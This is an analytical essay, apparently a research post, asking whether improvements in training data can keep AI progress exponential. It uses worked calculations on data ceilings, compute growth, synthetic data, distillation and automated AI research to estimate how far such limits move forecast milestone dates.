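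Filters will also keep improving. Suppose the gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP grows by another 1.5× a year and, as in the table, 30% of any gain (measured in OOMs) remains at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Better filters would then add about 0.05 OOMs a year to the gain at the frontier, while growth in compute would remove about 0.06. Small experiments would show steady exponential progress in data curation, but the gain in the largest models would barely change.

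## Can newly made data keep the gains coming?

Newly made data can probably extend the gains for several years, but a steady exponential rate would require spending on data to grow exponentially too. The supply of existing web text is fixed, and better filters only help developers choose from it. Developers can add to that supply every year with problems written by paid experts, text written by AI models and simulated tasks. But if a company buys the same amount of data every year, its collection grows by a smaller percentage each time. The collection doubles in the second year but grows by only a tenth in the eleventh.

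### A pipeline for missing skills

Much of the new data goes into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a training algorithm makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. This requires an environment for the model to work in, such as a copy of a shopping website, and a verifier that scores each attempt.

Suppliers that once labeled images and text now build these tasks, environments and verifiers, the Chinese technology publication 硅星人 reported in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). A record of one user's actions in an app can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a piece of office work for about 10,000 yuan. Expert time is also expensive. In October, recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour to help train models, PYMNTS reported in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

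Millidge expected slower progress because models need all this handmade material, whereas a system with truly general intelligence would not need experts to cover every skill. According to one reply to the essay, which drew the opposite conclusion, AI companies routinely find a valuable skill that their models lack, build data and environments to teach it, and include these in the next large training run. They could repeat this until AI had automated most jobs, even if the models still learned far less efficiently than people. Models also show some ability on tasks they never trained on, so each new skill might need less data than the last.

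The reply left open how much it would cost to give every major job the attention that coding and mathematics now get. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) raises the related question of who makes the training environments. A shortage of labor could slow reinforcement learning if people build most of them by hand, but if AI systems generate them, developers can make more by spending more on compute.

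Even if developers never stop making new data, it may not produce steady exponential growth. Suppose new data gives each of 100 occupations a single 10× gain, developers cover ten occupations a year, and data for one occupation doesn't improve performance in the others. Average progress across the occupations is then 0.1 OOMs a year, or 1.26×, for ten years. On a test of coding alone, the whole 10× gain arrives in the year developers cover coding, and later data adds nothing. Forecasts based on coding tasks should therefore account for how much data for other jobs improves coding.

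### A change that happens only once

A critic of the AI Futures Model argued that developers had improved their training data in a way they could not repeat. A model improves when its developer replaces strangers' arguments on a 2007 forum with every step of a proof by a trained mathematician, but the developer can't then replace the mathematician with someone better by the same margin.

The critic also suspected that AI progress had sped up temporarily because developers were scaling up expensive methods on which they had previously spent very little. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had increased the compute for reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. They could do this only because reinforcement learning had cost almost nothing before. If it now accounts for half the cost of training, another tenfold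 increase in its compute would make training 5.5 times as expensive.

The one-off argument is strong for any single kind of data but weaker for data as a whole, because developers can follow expert proofs with harder problems, longer projects and tasks from other fields, although each may cost more than the last. This is the pattern of successive ceilings described earlier, and spending determines how soon the next source arrives.

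Lifland replied that the forecast accounts for a possible temporary acceleration in its uncertainty about how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is now doubling. Lifland's median doubling time was then 5.5 months, slower than the most recent trend, which allowed for some of the recent speed not lasting. Lifland also gave the difficulty of creating long tasks as one reason for the later, adjusted forecast and for assuming that each doubling would be somewhat harder than it otherwise would be.

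A slower constant rate can give the right date for a milestone but the wrong path after it. If task lengths double every 3.6 months for a year and a half and every 8 months after that, they double about 8.7 times in four years, as they would with a steady doubling time of 5.5 months. Two years later, the steady forecast is 2.5 times too high. The forecasters also reduced their allowance for a slowdown in April 2026, when they moved to a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

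### How long can spending keep growing?

Redwood Research suggests treating bought data more like capital than like an algorithm. An algorithm consists of a few ideas that a company can reuse in every later training run, while a collection of bought data grows only when the company pays for more. Redwood Research adds that such data doesn't act like multiplying training compute by a fixed factor, so its value at one scale may not hold at another.

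A forecaster can still approximate its effect with the diminishing-returns curve from earlier. Research effort becomes yearly spending, I, and the running total becomes K, the stock of useful data, which loses value at a rate δ:

growth in K per year = I − δK

M = K^r

M is again the compute multiplier, here relative to a starting stock of 1. If spending grows 4× a year, K eventually does too. The lower estimate of data's past contribution was 2.0× a year, which would make r = 0.5, since 4^0.5 = 2. This value of r is probably too high, because some of the past gain came from better filtering, not from spending.

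The value of r also suggests a limit on data's share of the budget. Suppose a developer divides a fixed sum between compute, C, and data, D, to maximize effective compute, C × D^r. The best choice is D = rC. If r is 0.5, the developer should spend half as much on data as on compute, or a third of the total. Beyond that point, an extra dollar raises effective compute more if the developer spends it on compute.

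Spending on data is currently far below half of spending on compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May that the company expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, up from about $30 million in 2017 (财联社, *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元*, 2026). That is growth of 2.3× a year. The total includes spending on serving users as well as training.

Figures for data are much rougher. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including environments. According to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (2026), Mercor, which hires experts to train AI models, had annualized revenue of $2 billion in June 2026 and got about 91% of its first-half revenue from model developers. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese developers together spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports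 Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

If OpenAI spends $2 billion on data in 2026, or 4% of its compute spending, that percentage would have to rise 12.5-fold for data spending to reach half of compute spending. Millidge thought it plausible, without firm evidence, that data spending was growing as fast as compute spending, perhaps 3–4× a year. How long data spending would take to reach half depends mostly on how fast compute spending grows.

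| Growth in compute spending | Years to the limit if data spending grows 3× a year | Years if it grows 4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 1.5× a year | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 2× a year | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 2.6× a year | 17.7 | 5.9 |

The last row uses Redwood Research's estimate of past growth in spending on training runs, a rate that can't continue for long. After 5.9 years, OpenAI alone would be spending over $13 trillion a year on compute, so the whole budget would hit a limit before data's share did. The first two rows are more realistic, and in them data's share reaches its limit between 2028 and early 2030. Doubling the assumed starting amount to $4 billion would make those dates six months to a year earlier.

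OpenAI's finances are evidence for slower growth in the total. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to lose $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, so revenue would have to fund any large increase in spending that year. But Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that the company told investors in July that it planned to spend $856 billion on compute, up from a target of about $600 billion in February.

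Comparing data spending with all compute spending may also make the limit look too distant, since much of that compute serves customers. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026). Data spending of $2 billion is already over 10% of that. Using research and development spending as the base would shorten every time in the table by almost 40%, although the $19 billion figure includes salaries and is a year older.

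Spending on data may not be growing 3× a year. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier, and it expects its annualized revenue to rise from $2 billion in June to $2.8 billion in December, a pace of about 2× a year. Buyers have also become choosier. 硅星人 reports that model developers now calculate the return on purchased data, run experiments with and without it, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. One supplier's revenue can't establish how fast the whole market is growing. But if total spending is growing 2× a year, it will take longer to reach the limit only because the gains from data have already slowed. With r at 0.5, data would contribute 1.4× a year, not 2.0×.

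Gains would continue after the limit is reached, but data spending would then grow only as fast as the overall budget. If the budget grows 1.5× a year, data would eventually contribute about 1.2× a year.

If spending stopped growing, the result would depend on how quickly old data loses its value. If spending has been growing 4× a year and then stays flat, and old data keeps its full value, the data term grows 1.5× in the first year, 1.3× in the second and 1.2× in the third, and it never reaches a ceiling. If the stock of data instead loses half its value each year, it levels off, and the total remaining gain is only 1.7×. Some loss of value seems likely in reinforcement learning, because once a model succeeds at a task on every attempt, all its attempts get the same score and it learns nothing more from the task.

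### What synthetic data adds

Text written by AI models is much cheaper than expert work, so it could ease the limit on spending. The evidence for large gains is good, but so far the gains from any one method have leveled off.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on web text, AI-written text and mixtures of the two. Replacing a third of the web text with AI-written rephrasings let models reach the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the training set was large. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on ordinary web text, and the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Models with more than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily write better training text than models of that size. A developer therefore can't keep repeating the gain by adding more rephrased text or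 by using a larger model to write it.

In 2025, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, compared rephrasing training text with repeating it. After ten passes over the original text of a set of encyclopedia articles, its model correctly answered 23.8% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. It scored 27.4% after ten passes over one rephrased version, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten rephrased versions. The first rephrasing gave about 70% of the total improvement. Rephrasing helps a model learn the facts in a text, but it doesn't add new ones.

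The compute multiplier should also account for the compute used to generate the text. An 8-billion-parameter model uses about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per new token to read a passage and write a new version of similar length. If a third of the training text is new, generating it adds only 2.5% to the compute needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model, but nearly triples the total for a 1-billion-parameter model. A developer can spread this extra compute across several models by training them on the same text.

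Redwood Research treats AI-generated environments similarly. If making more of them only takes more compute, it seems natural to count that compute as part of training. The gains would then appear in the compute term, and crediting them to data as well would count them twice.

### Why distillation does not raise the frontier

Distillation can produce large compute multipliers that are weak evidence of progress at the frontier. Suppose a developer trains its largest model with 10²⁵ FLOP, then uses that model's output to train a smaller one that performs just as well with 10²⁴ FLOP, a multiplier of 10×. The developer can't use the same method to make a 10²⁵ FLOP run match a 10²⁶ FLOP model, because it would need output from that larger model, which doesn't exist yet. For this reason, Epoch AI notes that the usual definition of effective compute partly breaks down when it includes distilled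 models.

A trend fitted to the cheapest models at each level of ability can therefore show rapid improvement in data while the best models gain much less. Distillation is probably less important for frontier models, but Epoch AI thinks it may still play some role, and suggests that OpenAI may have partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from the larger GPT-4.5.

Synthetic data can improve the most capable models when something other than a stronger model supplies the missing information. If a model solves a hard problem once in every 20 attempts, a developer can generate 100 attempts, use a verifier to pick out the five or so that succeed, and train the model on those. This data is better than the model's usual work, even though the model wrote all of it. The added information comes from the verifier, so the method works best for tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can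 check the answer. The model must also succeed occasionally, which is why developers keep paying people to write problems that are hard for current models but not impossible.

Forecasters of frontier progress should therefore exclude distillation gains from the data term, or count the larger model's compute. They can include gains from verified attempts, but shouldn't assume the same rate of improvement for work that a computer can't check.

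### No slowdown in the overall trend

AI progress has sped up, according to METR's measurements, whereas it should have slowed if the one-off gains had already run out and nothing had replaced them. In a January update, METR (2026) found that the length of task AI systems complete half the time had doubled every 196 days over the full record (3.6× a year) and every 131 days since 2023 (6.9× a year). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days (10× a year), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models can now complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

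The doubling time is more reliable than the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all models equally shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which might affect the slope.

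This is good evidence against an overall slowdown so far, and against any forecast in which data gains have already collapsed and nothing else has made up for the loss. It is much weaker evidence that progress will stay exponential, because, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes, the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential.

The trend also doesn't isolate the effect of data, because larger training runs, better algorithms and more computing time per task all lengthen the tasks that a model can complete. If data's contribution fell from 2.0× to 1.4× a year while other software improvements sped up from 2.9× to 4.1×, total software progress would barely change. Something like this may be happening, since AI systems now do some of the research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes METR's *Independent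 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and that AI's own research probably caused most of the increase.

METR's tasks are also the kind for which developers can most easily make new data. Most involve software, machine learning or computer security, and a program can score the result. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI systems and judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. This gap is consistent with newly made data helping most where results are easy to check, but it would also appear if judgment were harder to learn.

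## How far does the choice move projected dates?

If training compute keeps growing at its recent pace, treating better data as a bounded gain instead of steady growth delays the projected date of a fairly distant milestone by about a year. If compute growth slows sharply, the same change can add more than five years. These figures come from illustrative calculations with round numbers, not forecasts. Nobody knows how much effective compute a given milestone needs, and the calculations leave out any speedup from AI doing the research.

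### Three worked cases

Suppose a milestone requires 6 OOMs more effective compute than today's best models have. Let r be the yearly growth, in OOMs, from training compute and all software other than data. (This is not the r that measured returns to research and spending in earlier sections.) Let g be the current yearly growth from data. If data keeps improving at that rate, the time to the milestone, T, satisfies:

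(r + g)T = 6

If data has only L OOMs left to give and starts at the same rate, then k = g/L, and the time t satisfies:

rt + L(1 − e^(−kt)) = 6

In the baseline case, training compute grows 5× a year, or 0.699 OOMs, and software 3×, or 0.477 OOMs. Data supplies 65% of the software growth, the share found in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, so g is 0.310. Compute growth plus the remaining 0.167 OOMs of software growth gives an r of 0.866. If the data term grows steadily, total growth is 1.176 OOMs a year, and the 6 OOMs to the milestone take 5.1 years.

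For the saturating term, let L be 1 OOM. That is close to what the 100× ceiling considered earlier would leave after the 12× gain since 2019. The equation has no simple algebraic solution, but a spreadsheet can solve it by repeating one step:

t = (6 − L + L × e^(−kt)) / r

The calculation starts from 5/0.866, or 5.77 years. Repeating it once gives 5.97 years, and repeating it again gives 5.96. The saturating term therefore delays the milestone by about ten months.

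The other two cases change one growth rate each. The fast-software case sets software growth at 10× a year, Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, and the slow-compute case reduces compute growth to 1.5× a year.

| Case | Compute | Software | r | g | Years if steady | Years if saturating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5× | 3× | 0.866 | 0.310 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Fast software | 5× | 10× | 1.049 | 0.650 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
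| Slow compute | 1.5× | 3× | 0.343 | 0.310 | 9.2 | 14.6 |

With December 2026 as the starting point, the saturating term moves the baseline date from early to late 2032, the fast-software date from mid 2030 to autumn 2031, and the slow-compute date from early 2036 to mid 2041.

### Why slower compute growth lengthens the delay

Subtracting the steady equation from the saturating one gives the delay:

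r(t − T) = gT − L(1 − e^(−kt))

Over a long enough period, the data term gets close to its ceiling and the exponential almost disappears, leaving:

delay ≈ (gT − L)/r

Here gT is what steady data growth would have contributed by the original date, and L is the most that saturating data can contribute. Compute and other software have to make up the difference, at r OOMs a year.

In the slow-compute case, steady data growth would have contributed 2.85 OOMs over 9.2 years. A ceiling of 1 OOM leaves a shortfall of 1.85 OOMs, which takes 5.4 years to make up at 0.343 OOMs a year. In the baseline case the shortfall is 0.58 OOMs, and the formula gives a delay of 0.67 years. The formula would be exact if data improved at full speed until it hit the ceiling and then stopped, but the data term is still below its ceiling when the milestone arrives, so the true delay is 0.85 years.

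Slower compute growth lengthens the true delay from 0.85 years to 5.4, a little over six times as long, for two reasons. The milestone is further off, so a forecast that assumes steady data growth relies on more years of data gains, and the shortfall is 3.2 times as large. Progress from everything else is also 2.5 times slower.

More distant milestones have longer delays for the same reason. Once data is near its ceiling, each additional OOM in the target adds about 0.3 years to the delay in the baseline case and 1.4 years in the slow-compute case.

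### How long compute can keep growing 5× a year

The 5× annual growth in training compute is well established but expensive. Epoch AI finds that training compute among the top five language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, as developers used more chips, trained for longer and bought better chips. Training costs have been rising 3.5× a year, and if they kept doing so for the 5.1 years of the baseline case, a frontier training run would cost about 600 times as much as it does now.

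Leading developers have increased their compute faster than the chip industry has grown, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows 4× a year and the world's total grows 3×, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Sustaining 4× a year would then require investment in chips and data centers to more than double every year, and that investment could be around $1 trillion in 2027.

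Spending on compute hasn't slowed yet. It is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). But the computing capacity of the AI chips added each quarter has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though these are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

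Some forecasters already assume slower compute growth. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes compute will grow 2.6× a year until 2029. After 2030, its growth declines gradually from 2× a year to 1.25× in 2058. If compute grew 2.5× a year in the worked example and software still grew 3×, the milestone would be 6.9 years away with steady data and 9.0 years away with saturating data.

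If developers stopped increasing their spending, their compute would grow roughly 1.5× a year, because the performance that a dollar buys has risen 1.49× a year since 2023. An immediate drop from 5× to 1.5× is unlikely, but a later one would still matter. If compute grows 5× a year for three more years and 1.5× a year after that, the milestone is 6.8 years away with steady data gains and 10.1 years away with saturating ones. The compute slowdown alone adds 1.7 years to the baseline and the data ceiling alone adds 0.9, but together they add 5.0.

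The two could well happen together. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) mention shortages of data and energy as possible reasons for progress to slow before 2030. Steady growth in newly made data also depends on developers spending more on expert-written problems and training environments, and that spending probably stops growing if their budgets do. So a forecaster who expects compute growth to fall to 1.5× a year because investment levels off has little reason to expect data to keep improving at its old rate.

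### Varying the ceiling and data's share

The ceiling of 1 OOM is an assumption, and the 65% share comes from small experiments. The table shows, for different values of each, how much later the milestone arrives if gains from data saturate than if they grow steadily. The shares of 40% and 70% are the ends of the range defended earlier, and 20% is roughly the largest share for data that is consistent with the studies of text prediction.

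| Data share of software progress | Gain left in data | Delay, baseline | Delay, fast software | Delay, slow compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | None | 1.8 years | 2.2 years | 8.3 years |
| 65% | 0.5 OOMs (3.2×) | 1.3 | 1.7 | 6.8 |
| 65% | 1 OOM (10×) | 0.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| 65% | 2 OOMs (100×) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 65% | 4 OOMs (10,000×) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 1 OOM | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 1 OOM | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
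| 70% | 1 OOM | 1.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 |

If compute keeps growing 5× a year, a ceiling on data gains would delay the baseline milestone by less than two years, even if those gains stopped today.

In the slow-compute case, a ceiling of 4 OOMs still causes a delay of 1.7 years, although data would have contributed only 2.85 OOMs by the steady date. This is because the curve starts to slow immediately. If data instead improved at full speed until it reached the ceiling, the milestone would arrive first and there would be no delay. The approximate formula gives a negative number here, so it no longer applies.

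The share of software progress that comes from data matters about as much as the ceiling. Raising that share from 40% to 70% roughly triples the delay in every case, because more growth is lost when data levels off and there is less growth from other software to offset the loss. The share doesn't affect the date projected under steady growth, which depends only on the total rate of software progress.

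### When the target moves too

For a fixed target, the overall rate of software progress affects the projected date more than the shape of the data term does. Anson Ho's 80% range for that rate runs from 2× to 50× a year. If compute grows 5× a year and data improves steadily, the target is 6.0 years away at the 2× rate and 2.5 years away at the 50× rate. Switching to a saturating data term adds only 0.6 years at 2× and 1.4 years at 50×.

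However, much of the uncertainty about past software progress cancels out if the forecaster sets the target by extrapolating a benchmark. Suppose a score has been rising by a points a year while effective compute grew by G OOMs a year, so each OOM has been worth a/G points. A milestone B points away then requires B × G/a OOMs. If effective compute grows by G′ OOMs a year in future, the time needed is:

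T = (B/a) × (G/G′)

When past and future growth are the same, G and G′ cancel, and the answer is the number of points divided by the points gained per year. Doubling the estimate of past growth also doubles the target, so the projected date doesn't change.

The August update from AI Futures Project includes a version of this calculation. The forecasters now report capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a constant number of points. They estimate that the best current AI scores 161 and that the top score is rising by 15 points a year.

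With baseline growth of 1.18 OOMs a year, each OOM would correspond to 12.8 points, and the target of 6 OOMs would be about 77 points away. If software has really been improving 10× a year, effective compute has been growing 1.70 OOMs a year, and each OOM corresponds to only 8.8 points. Gaining 77 points then takes 8.7 OOMs, so with steady data the milestone is still 5.1 years away. The fast-software case gave 3.5 years because the target was kept at 6 OOMs.

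A saturating data term does change the date, because it makes future growth differ from past growth. With the new target of 8.7 OOMs and 1 OOM left in data, the milestone is 7.3 years away, a delay of 2.2 years. The saturating forecast was 6.0 years in the baseline, so the faster estimate of software progress makes it later. The faster estimate implies that data produced more of the past benchmark gains, so losing most of that growth delays the milestone more.

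A forecaster also can't model a data ceiling by leaving data out of both past and future growth. Doing so reduces G and G′ equally, and the milestone is again 5.1 years away. The benchmark trend still includes the effect of better data, so the forecaster is implicitly assuming that the effect will continue.

Using different definitions for past and future growth produces errors that don't cancel. In August, AI Futures Project corrected such an error in its own model. The earlier version assumed that current progress was as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Because AI was already helping, this underestimated the growth in effective compute behind recent benchmark gains. The model then included AI's help in its projections, so it predicted an Automated Coder too soon. For example, if effective compute is growing 1.2 OOMs a year but a forecaster calibrates with 1.0, a milestone five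 years away at the current pace gets a target of 5 OOMs instead of 6. Projecting at 1.2 OOMs a year then gives a forecast of 4.2 years instead of five.

This cancellation does not apply to a target that comes from outside the benchmark trend, such as an estimate based on the human brain. For such a target, a higher rate of software progress brings the projected date closer.

### Forecasts that already slow down

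Adding these delays to a model in which software progress already slows would count the slowdown twice. In the baseline case, a saturating data term reduces average software progress from 3× a year to about 2× over the six years before the milestone. If a model already slows software progress by that much, for whatever reason, it gives the same date. Adding another 0.85 years for data would wrongly put the milestone 6.8 years away instead of 6.0.

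METR's simple model has such a slowdown built in. It starts with software improving 5× a year in January 2026 and uses this equation, where S is software efficiency and R is research output:

growth rate of S = R × S^(−β)

The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, like φ in the earlier equation for data. METR uses values from 0.3 to 1. After software has improved tenfold, the same amount of research produces growth half as fast if β is 0.3, and an eighth as fast if β is 0.9. The median date for AI to automate 99% of AI research and development is 2032. Assuming a β of 0.9 moves it only to 2034, partly because automation increases research output in the model.

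A β chosen for software as a whole already reflects any tendency for data improvements to get harder to find. To add a separate data ceiling, a forecaster should first take data out of the 5× and then choose a new β for the remaining software. If data was the part with the fastest diminishing returns, the new β should be lower.

The same applies to the larger model from AI Futures Project, which includes diminishing returns to software research and slower growth in compute and labor. In the December version, the forecasters' new projections for compute and labor alone made the date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than an Automated Coder, about a year later. A data ceiling added to this model should replace the part of Lifland's hand adjustment that covers data bottlenecks.

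### A published forecast with slower compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) predicts even longer delays from a compute slowdown, without any ceiling on data. In its model, the length of task that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve according to the diminishing-returns equation used earlier for data, with the compute that developers use for experiments as the research effort. The researchers assume that training and experiment compute grow together, so slower compute growth eventually slows algorithmic progress in the same proportion. Because task length and compute both grew at constant rates between 2019 and 2025, these assumptions imply that halving compute growth (in OOMs a year) also halves growth in task length.

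The researchers tested part of their model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of language models. Each family includes several sizes trained with nearly the same algorithms and data. Under their model, task length should rise in a straight line with compute when both are on logarithmic scales. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation. This rose to 95% when the researchers also adjusted for how well balanced each language model's parameters and training tokens were. The largest language models fell slightly below the line. The researchers consider this evidence consistent with their model but not decisive.

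One forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, which imply a slowdown from about 2028. It has AI reaching a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Delays grow with the difficulty of the milestone, as they do with a data ceiling, because more of the progress happens after the slowdown. If the line bends downward as results from the largest models suggest, the delay for week-long tasks at a 50% success rate rises from two years to seven.

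These projections are already outdated. At the pace METR reported in November, AI would go from 27-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month (about 170 hours) by autumn 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since 2025. The relationship between compute and software still matters for later milestones.

The slow-compute case above assumes that software keeps improving 3× a year, or 1.47× a year once data levels off. Under the rule used by Whitfill and colleagues, a drop in compute growth from 5× to 1.5× a year would slow software to 1.3× a year. Overall progress would be about four times slower than before the drop. Even without a data ceiling, the target of 6 OOMs would be 20 years away, compared with 9.2 years if software kept improving 3× a year. Their assumption about experiments can therefore matter more than the treatment of data.

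The model's algorithmic multiplier includes data, whose gains have no ceiling but slow down when compute growth does. If those gains were also capped at one order of magnitude, the milestone would move from 20.3 years away to 23.6. This 3.4-year delay is shorter than the 5.4-year delay in the slow-compute case because the model already slows data's contribution.

The 20-year figure depends on the assumption that compute is the only input to research. The researchers also tried a version in which human labor contributes too and keeps growing after compute growth slows. They used other researchers' estimates of how much labor matters to research at OpenAI and how fast the company's staff has grown. In this version, halving compute growth reduced growth in task length by about 45% instead of 50%. Their main model excludes the possibility of AI labor speeding up software progress without more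 compute, and they say their forecasts apply only until that happens.

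## What changes if AI automates the research?

Automated research would bring data gains sooner, but they would still stop at the ceiling unless AI systems could also produce better data than any now available. The worked cases above left out any speedup from AI doing the research. In forecasts that include this speedup, better software makes the AI researchers more productive, and they then improve the software further. A data ceiling can then determine whether progress speeds up or slows down, as well as delay milestones.

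### How the feedback loop works

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the loop with a company that has a fixed stock of chips. At first the chips run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

Suppose the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18. Two researchers need 3 months to write 6 papers, and four researchers need 4.5 months to write 18, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the first three doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, then one, two and four researchers finish them in 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month, and progress accelerates. Eth and Davidson call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion because it needs no additional hardware.

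Which of these happens depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This is the r estimated earlier for Stockfish, not the yearly growth rate in the worked cases. Software counts as having doubled when improvements of any kind help research as much as running twice as many AI researchers would.

One doubling of software takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Meanwhile the workforce has doubled. Dividing one by the other gives:

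time for the next doubling = time for the last × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. Each doubling takes 37% less time than the one before if r is 3, and 35% more if r is 0.7. Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the doubling time starts at one month, the first year brings roughly a 30-fold improvement.

### Where the estimate of r comes from

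In the Forethought analysis of automated research cited earlier, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that r will be between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI first fully automates AI research, with a median of 1.2. They imagine AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than it has been recently, with a median of 8. They give about a 60% chance that progress would then accelerate further.

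The median is the result of five adjustments to a measured value for computer vision.

| Adjustment | r |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware with its own easy discoveries | 1.7 |
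| Researchers will have used up some easy improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

Several of these steps rest on judgment, and the intermediate values are all above 1, some well above it, so r could easily fall on either side of the threshold. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

They also assume that r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at a limit 6 to 16 OOMs away. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 OOMs away, r drops below 1 after about 1.8 OOMs of progress, so acceleration in this middle case is brief. Across all their simulations, software alone has about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten.

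### How much of the remaining gain is better data?

Davidson and Houlden derive the 6 to 16 OOMs in two stages. They first suppose developers train the first fully automated researchers with about 10²⁸ FLOP. Matching the efficiency of human learning, which takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, would save about 4 OOMs. They widen this to a range of 2 to 6, then list ways to improve on human learning.

| Improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
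|---|---|
| More data | 10–100,000× |
| More relevant data | 3–10× |
| Higher-quality data | 3–300× |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10× |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3–30× |
| Better coordination between AI systems | 3–10× |

Together these items add up to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude (OOMs), but the researchers lower the upper end to 10 because some items may overlap. Before that reduction, the three data items account for 2 to 8.5 OOMs, which is half the total at the low end and about 60% at the high end.

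However, the largest item is the estimated gain from giving a brainlike learner much more experience, not from improving the text, so it isn't the kind of gain a data term measures. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years, far fewer than would be optimal under Chinchilla's ratio. Without that item, relevance and quality are worth 9× to 3,000×, or about 1 to 3.5 orders of magnitude.

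Even that range is hard to apply to language models. It compares ideal data with the experience of a human expert, who spends much of the day on other things, but developers have already selected the text they train models on. The quality estimate also includes demonstrations of work well beyond human ability, so part of the improvement is possible only if AI systems can produce better data than people ever have.

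### A data ceiling inside the loop

Automation raises the speed k in the saturating term, L(1 − e^(−kt)), because automated researchers can test filters and write problems faster. This doesn't change L if the total remaining gain is fixed.

This example uses the baseline case, in which software improves 3× a year, data supplies 65% of that growth, and 1 OOM of data gains remains. Automation makes all research eight times as fast, while training compute stays fixed. The speedup stays constant to isolate the effect of the ceiling on data gains.

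| Year after automation | Software gain if data improves steadily | Software gain if data saturates |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.8 OOMs | 2.3 OOMs |
| Second | 3.8 OOMs | 1.4 OOMs |
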